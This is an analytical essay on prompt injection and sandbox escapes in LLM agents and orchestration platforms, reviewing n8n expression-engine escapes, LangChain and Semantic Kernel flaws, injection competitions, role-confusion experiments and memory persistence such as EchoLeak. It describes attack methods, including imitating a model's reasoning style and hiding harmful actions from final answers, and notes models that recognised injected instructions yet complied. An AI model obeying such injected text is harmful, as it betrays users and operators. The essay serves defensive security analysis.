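*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes agent execution as "inherently unbounded" because an agent can combine its tools in every possible way. With five tools, there are 9,765,625 different sequences of ten calls, even ignoring differences in their arguments. If someone asks an email agent to summarise recent messages, neither the developer nor the user knows in advance which calls it will make. This makes it hard to check afterwards whether the agent did the task or followed an instruction hidden in one of the emails.

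An agent loop doesn't need to be Turing-complete to allow infinitely many sequences of tool calls. A finite automaton that can call either of two tools at each step, and never has to stop, already allows them. The specification "any tool in any order" is also very short, but it permits every sequence, including the attacks.

A useful specification has to account for what the user asked for. Sequeira and Iqbal give the example of an agent that forwards an email and then deletes it. This sequence is unusual and may mean an attacker is hiding a theft, but a user could also ask for exactly those two steps. No list of permitted sequences can distinguish the two cases, because the calls are the same.

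Sequeira and Iqbal argue that most deployed agents serve a narrow purpose and do not need to be unbounded. Their system learns from past legitimate runs which tools the agent normally calls and where the arguments come from. When the agent proposes an action, a classifier compares it with these patterns. If the result is unclear, the system checks sensitive arguments against a list of known values. If the result is still unclear, a language model compares the action with the user's request. On two public benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3% of the injections that would have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

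That is a good result for a defence that needs no handwritten rules. But a record of normal behaviour reflects only what users have asked for so far, so it is not quite a specification, and an unusual legitimate request may look like an attack. The system also checks only actions. If the courier's note leads the parcel assistant to tell a customer that a parcel is lost, the system has no action to block. Sequeira and Iqbal explicitly leave such cases out of scope.

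A developer can also make the agent itself easier to analyse by limiting its memory. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) classify agents by the memory limits their scaffold enforces. If the memory is bounded, existing verification tools can calculate, for example, the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state. If the agent can read and write unlimited memory, no general procedure can answer every such question. Koohestani and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose the weakest design that can do the job. Their classification covers only the loop's own memory, not the power of its tools, so a tool that runs code would still need separate analysis even if the agent has little memory.

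Unlimited memory makes an agent's behavior harder to predict, but it doesn't make a particular call harder to block. If a shop's agent can issue refunds and no refund may exceed the price of the order, ordinary code can compare the two amounts each time the agent requests a refund. This check works regardless of what the agent computed beforehand.

### Limits on real loops

*Neural Paging* (2026), which restates the universality result for agents with memory, assumes external storage that grows with the input. Deployed scaffolds limit the context, the number of steps and the cost, so strictly speaking they are all finite automata. This does not make them easy to analyse, since a laptop is also a finite automaton and is still hard to analyse.

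In practice, though, a model has much tighter limits than a laptop. A scaffold that stops after 50 model calls can carry out at most 50 steps of Schuurmans's machine, which is too few for any interesting program. But if the agent has a tool that runs code, one call can start a program that takes billions of steps, because the limit on model calls restricts only the computation that passes through the model.

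Long computations also need very reliable steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row without an error. At 99.9% the figure is about 693, and at 99.99% about 6,931. In the 2024 construction, an even chance of moving the head right once along 100 symbols would require an error rate of about one in 1.4 million steps.

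*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same calculation, a small improvement in already high accuracy greatly increases the length of task a model can complete. In its experiments, accuracy per step did not stay constant over a long task, and models sometimes corrected their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites evidence that failures cluster at particular stages and that warning signs precede them. Real agents can therefore do better or worse than pⁿ.

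Qiao and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. When a loop gave the model one operation at a time, accuracy on the longest expressions was 18 to 35 percentage points higher than when the model answered in one go. On short expressions, the loop sometimes did no better, or did worse, because a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

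Reliability is not a problem in the universality proofs because every step uses one of a small number of prompts, each tested beforehand. An ordinary agent's context changes with every result, so nobody can test all the inputs it might receive. An outsider running a long computation through the model therefore couldn't be sure that every step would work, although this should become less of a problem as models improve.

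Another objection is that customers buy agents because they are general, and if the designer wants the agent to do whatever its user asks, it is hard to see how any computation could be unintended. I think this is largely right about computation alone, but the designer still intends limits on whose requests the agent follows and what it may do with its permissions. For example, a shop may want an assistant that handles any question from a customer but doesn't let couriers issue refunds.

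### What general computation gives an attacker

An attacker who needs only one bad tool call gains almost nothing from universality. The user in Hardy's story about the compiler destroyed the billing records by supplying one file name. Likewise, if an assistant can issue refunds, an attacker only needs it to send one to the wrong person.

A modest amount of computation can help an attacker. An attack that stores information and chooses between two actions can wait for a particular kind of request, retry after an error, or continue in a later session. It can also spread its effect over several calls that each look harmless, which makes it harder to catch by checking calls one at a time. All of this needs only a few states and somewhere to store them. Attackers who want heavy computation can usually do it on their own machines and send the agent the result.

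## Orchestration code that evaluates data as code

An outsider's best way to get general computation from an agent is to bypass the model and find scaffold code that runs their text as a program.

Orchestration platforms, which connect online services and pass data between them, contain a lot of such code. More than 230,000 organisations use one such platform, n8n, to build workflows from blocks called nodes. A workflow might start when somebody fills in a web form, ask a language model to draft a reply, and send the reply by email. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Cohen and Fogel found four ways to make n8n run text it should not have run. n8n patched all four after they reported them. Both work for Pillar Security, a vendor that benefits when such findings look serious.

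### What an expression engine does

Users of n8n write an expression wherever a fixed setting won't work. Pillar Security gives everyday examples, such as converting an email address to lower case or extracting an order number from the previous node's results. Each expression is a short piece of JavaScript between special brackets. A component called the expression engine runs it, as n8n's *Expression engine* explains.

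JavaScript on a server can read files and start other programs. n8n ran expressions in a process that also held the key to every stored password and access token, so it needed a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps expressions away from the files, other programs and the key. The sandbox that Cohen and Fogel studied worked in three stages.

1. It parsed the expression into a syntax tree, which labels each part with a type, such as a comparison or a list.
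2. It walked through the tree and replaced each bare name with a lookup among the values that the workflow may use. A name that would normally lead to the server's own functions then led nowhere.
3. It compiled the rewritten tree and ran it, with further checks for forbidden properties along the way.

In stage 2, the code chose how to rewrite a name based on the type of syntax around it, and it had rules for 25 types. It left names in any other type of syntax unchanged and carried on. The programmers had relied on the TypeScript compiler to warn them if their rules missed a type, but the definitions it used omitted the type that later mattered, so it gave no warning.

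Cohen and Fogel call this approach "enumerate and block". The defender has to list every construct that could be dangerous, because an attacker can use any one that is missing. JavaScript's standards committee also keeps adding syntax, so a complete list may have a gap a year later.

### Patches and further escapes

An escape, in the table below, is an expression that runs commands on the n8n server.

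| Date | What got through | n8n's response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | a combination of constructs that the rewriter's authors had not foreseen | a patch two days later |
| 24 December 2025 | another route to the same result | nine security fixes in January |
| 7 February 2026 | a type of syntax with no rewriting rule | a patch on 25 February that added the rule and blocked several names outright |
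| 22 July 2026 | two more escapes | new versions |
| 8 September 2026 | a flaw in how the engine generated code | new versions |

The first three rows are Cohen and Fogel's own findings. GitLab's *GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m* (2026) and Snyk (2026) describe the July escapes, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes the September escape.

The nine January fixes all checked expressions as they ran. The February escape happened during the rewriting, before those checks, so a single expression bypassed all nine. Other research teams found their own escapes in the same months.

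Every escape in the table required an account with permission to create or edit workflows. On a shared installation, any customer could have such an account, but someone without one could not use these flaws directly.

### The count of 25 out of 72

Cohen and Fogel used a specification that lists 72 types of JavaScript syntax. Of these, 25 (35%) have rules, and they propose this percentage as a measure of how well a sandbox covers its language. They treat the 47 types without rules as the weird machine's instruction set.

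They confirmed only one of the 47 as exploitable, the type behind the February escape. They write that they have not individually tested the other 46, but elsewhere in the paper they describe finding that escape by having a language model write candidate expressions for every unhandled type and trying each one on the sandbox. They grade the 47 by inspection alone, rating 2 as critical, 4 as high, 10 as medium and 31 as low, meaning unlikely to help an attacker.

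One of the July escapes also used a type outside the 25. It may belong in the confirmed total, but GitLab's advisory does not attribute the escape to the missing rule.

Full coverage would not have made the sandbox safe either. The escape of 24 December used a type on the list of 25, so a rewriter with rules for all 72 could still have missed it. The other 47 types are more useful as a list of places to look for escapes. Cohen and Fogel estimate that working through them takes hours instead of months when a language model generates the test cases.

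### How a form field became code

Form nodes in n8n publish web forms that anyone can fill in without an account. Suppose a form asks for a visitor's name and the next page thanks them by name. In the faulty versions, n8n could evaluate that page twice. It first replaced the expression in the page's template with the visitor's answer, which it treated as plain text. It then scanned the finished page for expression brackets and evaluated anything inside them.

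If the visitor had typed an expression instead of a name, n8n copied it into the page on the first pass and ran it on the second, because the page did not record which text came from the workflow's designer and which from the visitor. A programmer who reviewed either pass alone would have found nothing wrong, since the first never ran the visitor's text and the second was meant to run only the designer's.

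The fix was to remove the scanning pass, which was unnecessary because the filling pass already evaluated every expression a designer intended.

Cohen and Fogel open their paper with an attacker who submits one message to a company's contact form and takes every stored credential within minutes. *CVE-2026-27493 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a much narrower flaw, which required an unusual setting that designers have no practical reason to choose and would probably notice if they chose it by accident. An attacker would have to know of such a form or find one by chance. The injected expression could then read only the data available to expressions, and running commands on the server required a separate sandbox escape. Such an escape existed until n8n patched both flaws on the same day.

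A scaffold could make the same mistake with tool outputs. The parcel assistant's scaffold inserts the courier's note into a template for the model to read. If a later step scanned the assembled text for template syntax and evaluated what it found, code in the note could run before the model read it.

### Three additions to the theory

Cohen and Fogel argue that the theory of weird machines needs three extensions to cover systems like n8n. The first is to allow for an attacker's instruction set that grows, since JavaScript gains new syntax while a processor's instructions are fixed.

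The sandbox escapes themselves meet all four conditions for a weird machine. Expressions are meant to read workflow data and never run commands on the server, users control the expressions, an escape is a transition that nobody designed, and after escaping, the user chooses which commands to run. Growth in the expression language affects only the third condition, the unintended transition. New syntax helps an attacker only if it leads out of the intended machine, so a growing language adds possible instructions, most of which may be useless.

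Upgrading the JavaScript runtime can still make a sound sandbox unsound by adding language features, even if the sandbox's own code doesn't change. The February escape, however, relied on syntax older than n8n, so the sandbox had that gap from the start.

Their extension about composition fits the test better. A designer wants a visitor's name to appear as text, but any visitor controls that name and decides what the injected expression does. The unintended transition, in which n8n evaluates the name, occurs only when the two passes run in sequence. Under the unusual setting, the two passes together therefore meet all four conditions, though neither does alone.

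The idea is less new than Cohen and Fogel suggest. SQL injection involves the same relation between a web application and its database, and NVD classifies the form flaw as "second-order" injection, an established name for text that one component handles harmlessly and another later executes. Cohen and Fogel also compare the two passes to return-oriented programming. Still, their example is very clear and shows why reviewing components one at a time misses such flaws.

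They call the third extension "trust laundering". Each stage of a workflow is built as if its input were as trustworthy as the stage itself, so an outsider's text gains authority as it moves along. They describe a workflow in which a public form takes a customer's query, one node adds details, another formats the result, and the last sends a reply using the company's stored credentials, though nobody decided to trust the customer's text. Such a workflow breaks the rule "Once tainted, always untrusted", which Lynch and Harang (2025), two security specialists at NVIDIA, give in their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*.

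Trust laundering explains how outsiders can control the input of components far from the form, whose programmers may have assumed that no outsider could reach that input. Cohen and Fogel's example doesn't show how much harm this control can do, because their attacker has already escaped the sandbox and edits the nodes directly. Trust laundering by itself does not make a weird machine. A company that automates its replies wants its credentials to send messages containing customers' words, so the workflow makes no unintended transition when it sends them.

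An n8n flaw disclosed in June 2026 is better evidence. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54306* (2026) concerns public webhooks, addresses at which a workflow receives data from other services. A crafted message could add fields to the workflow's data while n8n was copying it. Later nodes treated these fields as normal values, and could then act on the wrong records or send requests using the workflow owner's credentials. The advisory describes the workflow as a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. How much an attacker could control the workflow depended on which nodes came after the webhook.

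### Whether such sandboxes can be fixed

Cohen and Fogel call enumerate-and-block sandboxes "unfixable" and cite the series of escapes as empirical proof. They also point to two precedents. Java's developers deprecated its built-in sandbox, the SecurityManager, after years of escapes and patches. The maintainers of vm2, a popular JavaScript sandbox, deprecated it in 2023 and later revived it, but it failed again in 2026. The July and September escapes from n8n fit the same pattern.

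This is strong evidence that such sandboxes keep failing even when a fast, competent team maintains them, but it does not prove that they must fail. It also does not bear on the form flaw, which n8n fixed by deleting code.

The sandbox's designers could also have made the rewriter reject any expression containing syntax it had no rule for. The February escape would then have failed, and new syntax would have done no harm until somebody wrote a rule for it. Cohen and Fogel recommend much the same approach, which they call "policy inversion", where the sandbox allows only the few constructs that workflows need and rejects everything else.

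Allowlists can fail too. Cohen and Fogel's table of broken sandboxes lists expr-eval, a JavaScript library for evaluating mathematical expressions, as an "allowlist evaluator". It was meant to be safer than JavaScript's built-in way of running text as code, and more than 250 other packages depend on it. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025) traces the flaw to the values supplied alongside an expression, where an attacker could define their own functions.

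The label is a little generous, because the library had no list of safe functions until the patch, which also required developers to register any others. Before that, the library restricted the syntax of expressions but not which functions they could call, so its small language gave little protection against attackers who could bring in powerful functions as data.

*SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* makes a clearer case against relying on allowlists. SCI is an interpreter for the Clojure language that gives a program access only to selected functions. Its author, Borkent, now considers it unsafe as a sandbox on JavaScript servers because a handful of the functions it allows by default can read or write any property of a JavaScript value. A program can use them to reach everything the sandbox was supposed to withhold. A single powerful function can therefore make an allowlist unsafe,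 and it can be hard to work out how powerful each function is.

Cohen and Fogel therefore regard isolation as the minimum, with an allowlist on top. Isolation means running expressions where they can't reach the server's files or keys, so that an escape gains the attacker little. They report that n8n still relied on the old sandbox in March 2026. Since version 2.35.0, the n8n server by default runs expressions in a V8 isolate, a compartment with its own memory inside the JavaScript engine, and n8n has deprecated the old expression engine.

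According to the package's documentation, as reproduced in Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime*, each isolate gets 128 megabytes of memory and five seconds per expression by default, and the old syntax checks remain as a further layer. An isolate still shares a process with the rest of n8n, and the documentation lists separate processes for expressions only as a future step. Longer scripts, which users write in Code nodes, can already run in a separate process. n8n's *Task Runners for Code node* introduced this as a beta, and n8n made it the default in version 2.0.

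The early evidence on isolates is fairly good. The September flaw in the old engine let attackers run code but did not affect the isolate engine. NVD's *CVE-2026-72769 Detail* (2026) records an escape from the isolate engine, in which an expression could obtain an object belonging to the main process and corrupt it, causing a denial of service. If an attacker can do no more than that, the flaw does not meet the fourth condition.

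Many expressions don't need a general-purpose language. Since version 2.43.0, n8n has had an optional evaluator that handles a fixed set of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values, without the sandbox. The main engine still runs every other expression, so the option does not restrict what users can write. If a platform's users needed only those fixed operations, it would not have to run or sandbox JavaScript for expressions.

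### The same mistakes in agent frameworks

Developers often build scaffolds with an agent framework, a library that supplies the loop, the tool connections and the memory. Two advisories describe similar faults in widely used frameworks.

The flaw in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel was in a search filter for records held in memory. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds hotels. The framework inserted the city's name into a one-line Python program and evaluated the program to pick out matching hotels. Microsoft's researchers found a way around the blocklist meant to catch dangerous code. Version 1.39.4 fixes the flaw with an allowlist of syntax, an allowlist of functions, and a rule that the filter may refer by name only to the record it is examining. It also keeps a blocklist. In its advisory, GitLab suggests avoiding the in-memory store in production as a workaround.

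LangChain's fault was in deserialisation, the step that turns saved text back into objects a program can use. The framework marks its own saved objects with a special key. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) reports that it did not escape this key when it appeared in a user's data, so LangChain loaded that data as one of its own objects. As with n8n's forms, a user's copy of the framework's marker looked the same as the original in the saved text. An attacker could use this to extract secrets. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the core package fix the fault.

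Ordinary code can avoid the Semantic Kernel fault by comparing each record's city with the name it receives, without making that name part of a program. Parameterised queries use the same idea.

### Flaws that need no model

None of these flaws requires a language model. The n8n flaws exist in workflows that never call one, and LangChain's loader handles marked data the same way regardless of who wrote it. In Microsoft's demonstration, a model passed the hostile text to a tool as an argument, but an ordinary web page that sent a visitor's choice of city to the same function would have had the same vulnerability. Microsoft says the model worked as designed and the framework should not have trusted its output. It advises developers to treat any argument that a model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

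Cohen and Fogel leave open whether their account of composition extends to a workflow that includes a language model. In the form flaw, a programmer can read the scanning code and work out exactly which strings it will evaluate, but nobody can work out an equivalent list for a model that reads a courier's note.

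## Whether text in tool outputs programs an agent

When n8n ran a visitor's answer as an expression, a programmer could point to the line of code responsible. Suppose the parcel assistant can also issue refunds, and a courier's note gets it to issue one. The scaffold copied the note into the context, the model requested a refund, and ordinary code issued it. No line of that code treats the note as a program. Anyone who wants to call the note a program has to argue that the model ran it, and the argument has four premises:

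1. Tool outputs reach the model through the same channel as its instructions.
2. Nothing enforces a boundary between the two.
3. Outsiders can steer the model often enough to matter.
4. What the agent then does lies outside what its designer intended.

### A shared channel

The chat template joins everything into one sequence of tokens, so instructions and data do share a channel, but this is weak evidence that text in tool outputs programs an agent. An ordinary computer also keeps programs and data in the same memory, and a network carries addresses and contents over the same cable. Sharing a channel is harmless if the receiver can tell the two apart, and the template marks where each turn begins and whose it is.

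However, the model can only use the marks that reach it, and scaffolds often discard some. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured the effect using 100 injections from real web pages. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read the replies to see whether the model had followed the injected text instead of summarising.

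| Format of the page | Followed the injection | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| plain text, all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Most of the injections they collected were invisible to human visitors, for example because the text had the same colour as the background. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that reveals this. The figures for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some pages were too long for some models. The snapshot is therefore the fairer comparison, and plain text still did about three and a half times worse than the snapshot. A developer who strips a page down to its words therefore makes the shared channel more dangerous than it has to be.

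### Whether anything enforces a boundary

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, describes it as placing system instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in third-party content. This training has an effect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to send a secret file to an outside server. The command worked at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models they tested, and 26% of the time on the remaining model.

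They then changed only the page's wording, adding text in the style of the model's own reasoning, and success rose to between 56% and 70% on every model. The page still had the tag that marks a tool output.

To find out why, Ye and colleagues built probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained each probe to work out which tag surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, a probe could learn only what the tags did to the model. They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening:

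- With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning.
- With all the tags removed, the figure was 83%.
- With the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85% again.

In a related test, text that sounded like a user but carried the tool tag got only a 9 to 20% probability of being tool output. Ye and colleagues conclude that models infer the source of text mainly from how it sounds.

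They also say that the boundary does not exist inside the model. That is a strong claim to base on a probe, and the models did reject most of the plain commands. Ye and colleagues attribute the rejections to memorised attack patterns, but their attack results come from six OpenAI models released in 2025, and other training might produce a sturdier boundary.

The premise requires a weaker claim than that. A component enforces a boundary only if it makes crossing it impossible whatever the text contains, as a parameterised query does for a database. Training doesn't enforce the boundary because it only makes crossing less likely. Models also don't always resist attacks they notice, as in six of Khodayari and Acharya's runs, where the model pointed out the malicious instruction and complied with it anyway.

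### How often outsiders succeed

The best evidence on deliberate attacks comes from a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with several AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a job, such as sorting email, fixing code or operating a website, and the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as a message in a tool output. To succeed, the participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, usually, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the answer.

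The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, they succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8%) than against agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). A model's score on a hard science test was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks.

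The success rate per attempt mixes beginners' first guesses with finished attacks, and an attacker can try many attempts and keep one that works. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 139 of them for an even chance of success at a 0.5% rate, and eight at 8.5%. A sceptic can fairly say that something that works once in 200 tries is too unreliable to count as programming, but an average over all attempts doesn't measure how reliable a finished attack is.

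It then matters how often a successful attack works again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, those against the Claude and GPT families succeeded at least half the time. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 in the rerun set also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but attacks that had broken only weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

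One group of attacks comes close to what Bratus and colleagues meant by a weird instruction. The group's 63 attacks differ by only a sentence or a few words, yet they worked against nine models and in 21 scenarios, each with its own harmful action. Participants could change what the agent did by changing a small part of a fixed template, much as a programmer changes the argument of an instruction.

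The competition's conditions favoured attackers. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a courier would have neither advantage. The organisers asked vendors to turn off their protective filters, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns, they ran most attacks once per model, and participants spread their effort unevenly. The models date from 2025, and their successors can be much harder to attack. When the organisers later added Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the rerun attacks succeeded against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

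None of this shows how often agents encounter such text. To look for it on the public web, Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, added results from two services that scan the internet, and checked the 31,206 matches. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the crawl alone, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

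Few of these were attempts to take over an agent. More than half were meant to make a model produce garbage. About 4,100 told models not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Site operators had written 78% of the injections into their own pages. In the summarising test, models followed the injected text in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models followed it in 4.2% of their runs, and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

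A search for known phrases misses injections worded in a new way or written in another language, so the counts are a lower bound. The method also weakens the evidence for one of the study's main findings, that 99% of the injections override the model's task directly instead of persuading it. Many of the search phrases were themselves direct overrides, so the search was bound to find mostly those. The models also had no tools, so the worst an injection could do was ruin a summary.

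The two studies cover very different outsiders. Most of the text written to steer agents on the web is a fixed string aimed at any agent that reads it, and it rarely works. Competitors wrote their text for a known task and got immediate feedback. The premise about steering holds for someone who can practise on the same agent or a similar one, but it is weak for a stranger who leaves a stock phrase on a page.

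### What the designer intended

A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so the model's own design rules out no output. Its developers also want it to follow instructions, including some that it finds in its data. A stranger's instruction can therefore count as unintended only because of the agent's purpose.

That purpose is hard to define. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, defines an attack as an unauthorised tool call that departs from the objective set by the system prompt and the user's intent. But the system prompt is ordinary prose, and part of the user's intent is unstated. The instruction hierarchy doesn't define the purpose either, because it ranks instructions that conflict. If a web page suggests reading a second page, and neither the developer nor the user has mentioned doing so, there is no conflict to resolve.

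In the competition, the harmful action was always related to the agent's job. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the injected text gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Email agents routinely mark messages as read, and doing so was wrong here only because it went against what the user wanted.

For some agents, though, a partial specification is enough. The shop can state that nothing a courier writes may lead to a refund. A developer can also specify limits on influence instead of actions, as Garby and colleagues do with their labels. Their machine-checked proofs cover the actual program that calls the model. The premise fails where nobody can state a limit. For example, if a note makes the assistant more apologetic than usual about a late parcel, the shop may dislike the result but can hardly say that its design forbade it.

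### Text that returns in later sessions

In Hardy's story, the attack ended once the attacker had destroyed one file. An agent with retrieval or memory, however, can keep an outsider's text and read it again later. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens.

In **retrieval-dependent persistence**, the text is stored in an email, document or calendar entry and takes effect only when somebody's query matches it and a search brings it into the context. The outsider who wrote the text therefore can't choose when it takes effect. In **retrieval-independent persistence**, the text gets into a memory that the scaffold adds to every session, so no matching query is needed.

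EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was retrieval-dependent. After an outsider emailed a user, the user might ask Copilot a question, and the retrieval pipeline could place the email in the same context as private company data. The model would then follow the email's instructions, and its output would send some of the private data to the outsider without the user clicking on anything. According to Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", the security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft later released a fix. Because the email stayed in the mailbox, it was like a stored program that could run again but could not change.

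Brodt and colleagues also describe a demonstration from October 2024 that exploited ChatGPT's memory, as the attack described earlier did. Text stored there directed ChatGPT to keep fetching new commands from a public web page, so whoever controlled that page could change what the assistant did without injecting anything into the memory again.

If m₁ is the memory at the start of one session and m₂ the memory at the start of the next, then

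m₂ = f(s, u, d, m₁)

where s, u and d are the system prompt, the user's message and the outside data, and f is whatever the model and scaffold do to update the memory. Once an outsider's line is in m₁, it can survive into m₂ and beyond, even if no later tool output contains it. It also returns as a note about the user, an example of what Cohen and Fogel call trust laundering.

Saving text is an intended transition for the memory feature, but saving a stranger's instruction as if it were the user's own preference is not, so the defence that the feature only did its job is half right. An outsider who manages to get such an instruction saved has some state to work with, though much less control than the researchers had in the universality proofs.

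It is unclear how common such persistence is. Brodt and colleagues collected 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Seventeen involve persistence: nine through retrieval, six through memory and two by other means. Many of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations, which show what is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens. The count of seventeen also relies on a broad definition of persistence, which includes an email waiting in a mailbox.

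Two thirds of the archived web pages that Khodayari and Acharya checked had contained an injection a year before the October 2025 crawl. This shows only how old the surviving injections were, since the researchers could not count any that had disappeared before the crawl. Injections appeared less durable after the crawl, with about a third of those in ordinary page elements gone by January 2026.

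### Rival descriptions and their remedies

Three other descriptions of prompt injection are in circulation, and they matter mainly because they point developers towards different repairs.

David C recommends that developers stop treating prompt injection as code injection and think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities could repair Tymshare's compiler, but David C doubts that anyone can repair a language model similarly, so the remedies limit the damage. Ordinary code should restrict what the agent can do. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, so an assistant that has read a courier's note would lose its refund tool. This rule came from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it should not use a language model for the job.

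This is probably the most useful description for someone building an agent, because it directs attention to permissions. It fits less well when the note only leads the assistant to tell a customer something false, since the assistant then makes no privileged request. It is also compatible with the idea that the note is a program. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), places prompt injection in a single category called "Instruction Injection and Confused-Deputy Attacks" and includes SQL injection among the standard weakness classes it lists for it.

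Ye and colleagues found evidence against the social engineering view, which holds that an attacker talks a model into misbehaving as a fraudster talks a bank clerk into it. If that view were right, an absurd story would work less well than a plausible one, and developers should teach models to be more sceptical. Ye and colleagues tested this by varying the justification for a harmful request in text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. When they kept the argument but removed the style of the model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%.

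The competition's results are less clear. Attempts that offered rewards or threatened punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time, close to the 4.3% for imitation reasoning, the most successful strategy. But most attempts combined several strategies, so neither figure measures the effect of a single strategy.

The comparison with social engineering fits better for impersonation. A clerk may obey a caller who sounds like the manager, even if the request is odd. Banks deal with this by calling back on a known number, which identifies the caller by the line rather than the voice. The equivalent for an agent is to keep a record, outside the model, of where each piece of text came from, so that the wording of the text can't alter the record.

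**Malware.** Brodt and colleagues call prompts that behave like malicious software "promptware". They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. initial access, when the text enters the context;
2. privilege escalation, when it gets past the model's safety training;
3. reconnaissance, when it finds out what the agent can reach;
4. persistence;
5. command and control, when the attacker updates its instructions remotely;
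6. lateral movement, when it spreads to other agents, users or systems;
7. the final action, such as theft or fraud.

Few attacks include every stage, but at least 21 of the 36 cases reach four or more. The number of stages tends to rise over time, from two or three in 2023 to as many as five later. Some of this rise may reflect what researchers chose to demonstrate, since an attack with more stages makes a better paper.

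Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay by the same four researchers, uses the list to advise defenders to assume that hostile text will get in and to break the attack at a later stage, for example by protecting memory or restricting what the agent may do. This is sensible for an assistant with memory, email and web access, but it adds little for the shop, where one false refund completes the attack. The malware comparison also doesn't explain why the model runs the text.

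If injected text is a program for a weird machine, one that nobody designed, then blocking particular phrases should fail because the attacker can reach the same result with different instructions. David C gives the same warning about blocklists, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight defences and found that those working on the text itself added little overhead but gave no robust guarantee against sophisticated attacks. It reports that isolating untrusted data from the agent's decisions gives more protection but can severely reduce what the agent can do in complex tasks.

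Unlike the others, the weird-machine description also suggests restricting what the courier can send, so that as few strings as possible reach the unintended machine.

### Which of the four conditions hold

The test for a weird machine must be applied to a specific component, and the candidate here is the whole agent, including its model, scaffold, tools and permissions. The model alone is unsuitable because nobody can say which of its outputs are unintended. The scaffold alone is also unsuitable because its code may have worked perfectly.

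For an assistant that can issue refunds, the conditions come out as follows.

- **A partial specification exists.** The shop can say that couriers' notes must never cause refunds, though it cannot specify every answer the assistant might give.
- **Outsiders control some of the input.** Couriers write the notes.
- **The input can cause an unintended transition.** The assistant can go from reading a note to issuing a refund. Its memory is uncorrupted throughout, so, as with Hardy's compiler, the condition holds only in the wider sense that Paykin and colleagues' objection introduced.
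- **The outsider can steer what follows.** Competitors got agents to take specific actions, and many of their attacks worked again, but far less dependably than the dispenser's inputs did. Memory gives an outsider more control, because one success can affect many sessions.

The original assistant is a weaker candidate because it has only one read-only tool, so a courier can at most make it give a false answer.

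Even in the stronger case, the definition is under strain. In Dullien's account, each state and input lead to exactly one next state, so an unintended transition either exists or does not. A model that chooses its words partly at random might, very rarely, request a refund after reading a harmless note. The useful comparison is then between two probabilities:

P(refund | s, u, hostile note) and P(refund | s, u, ordinary note)

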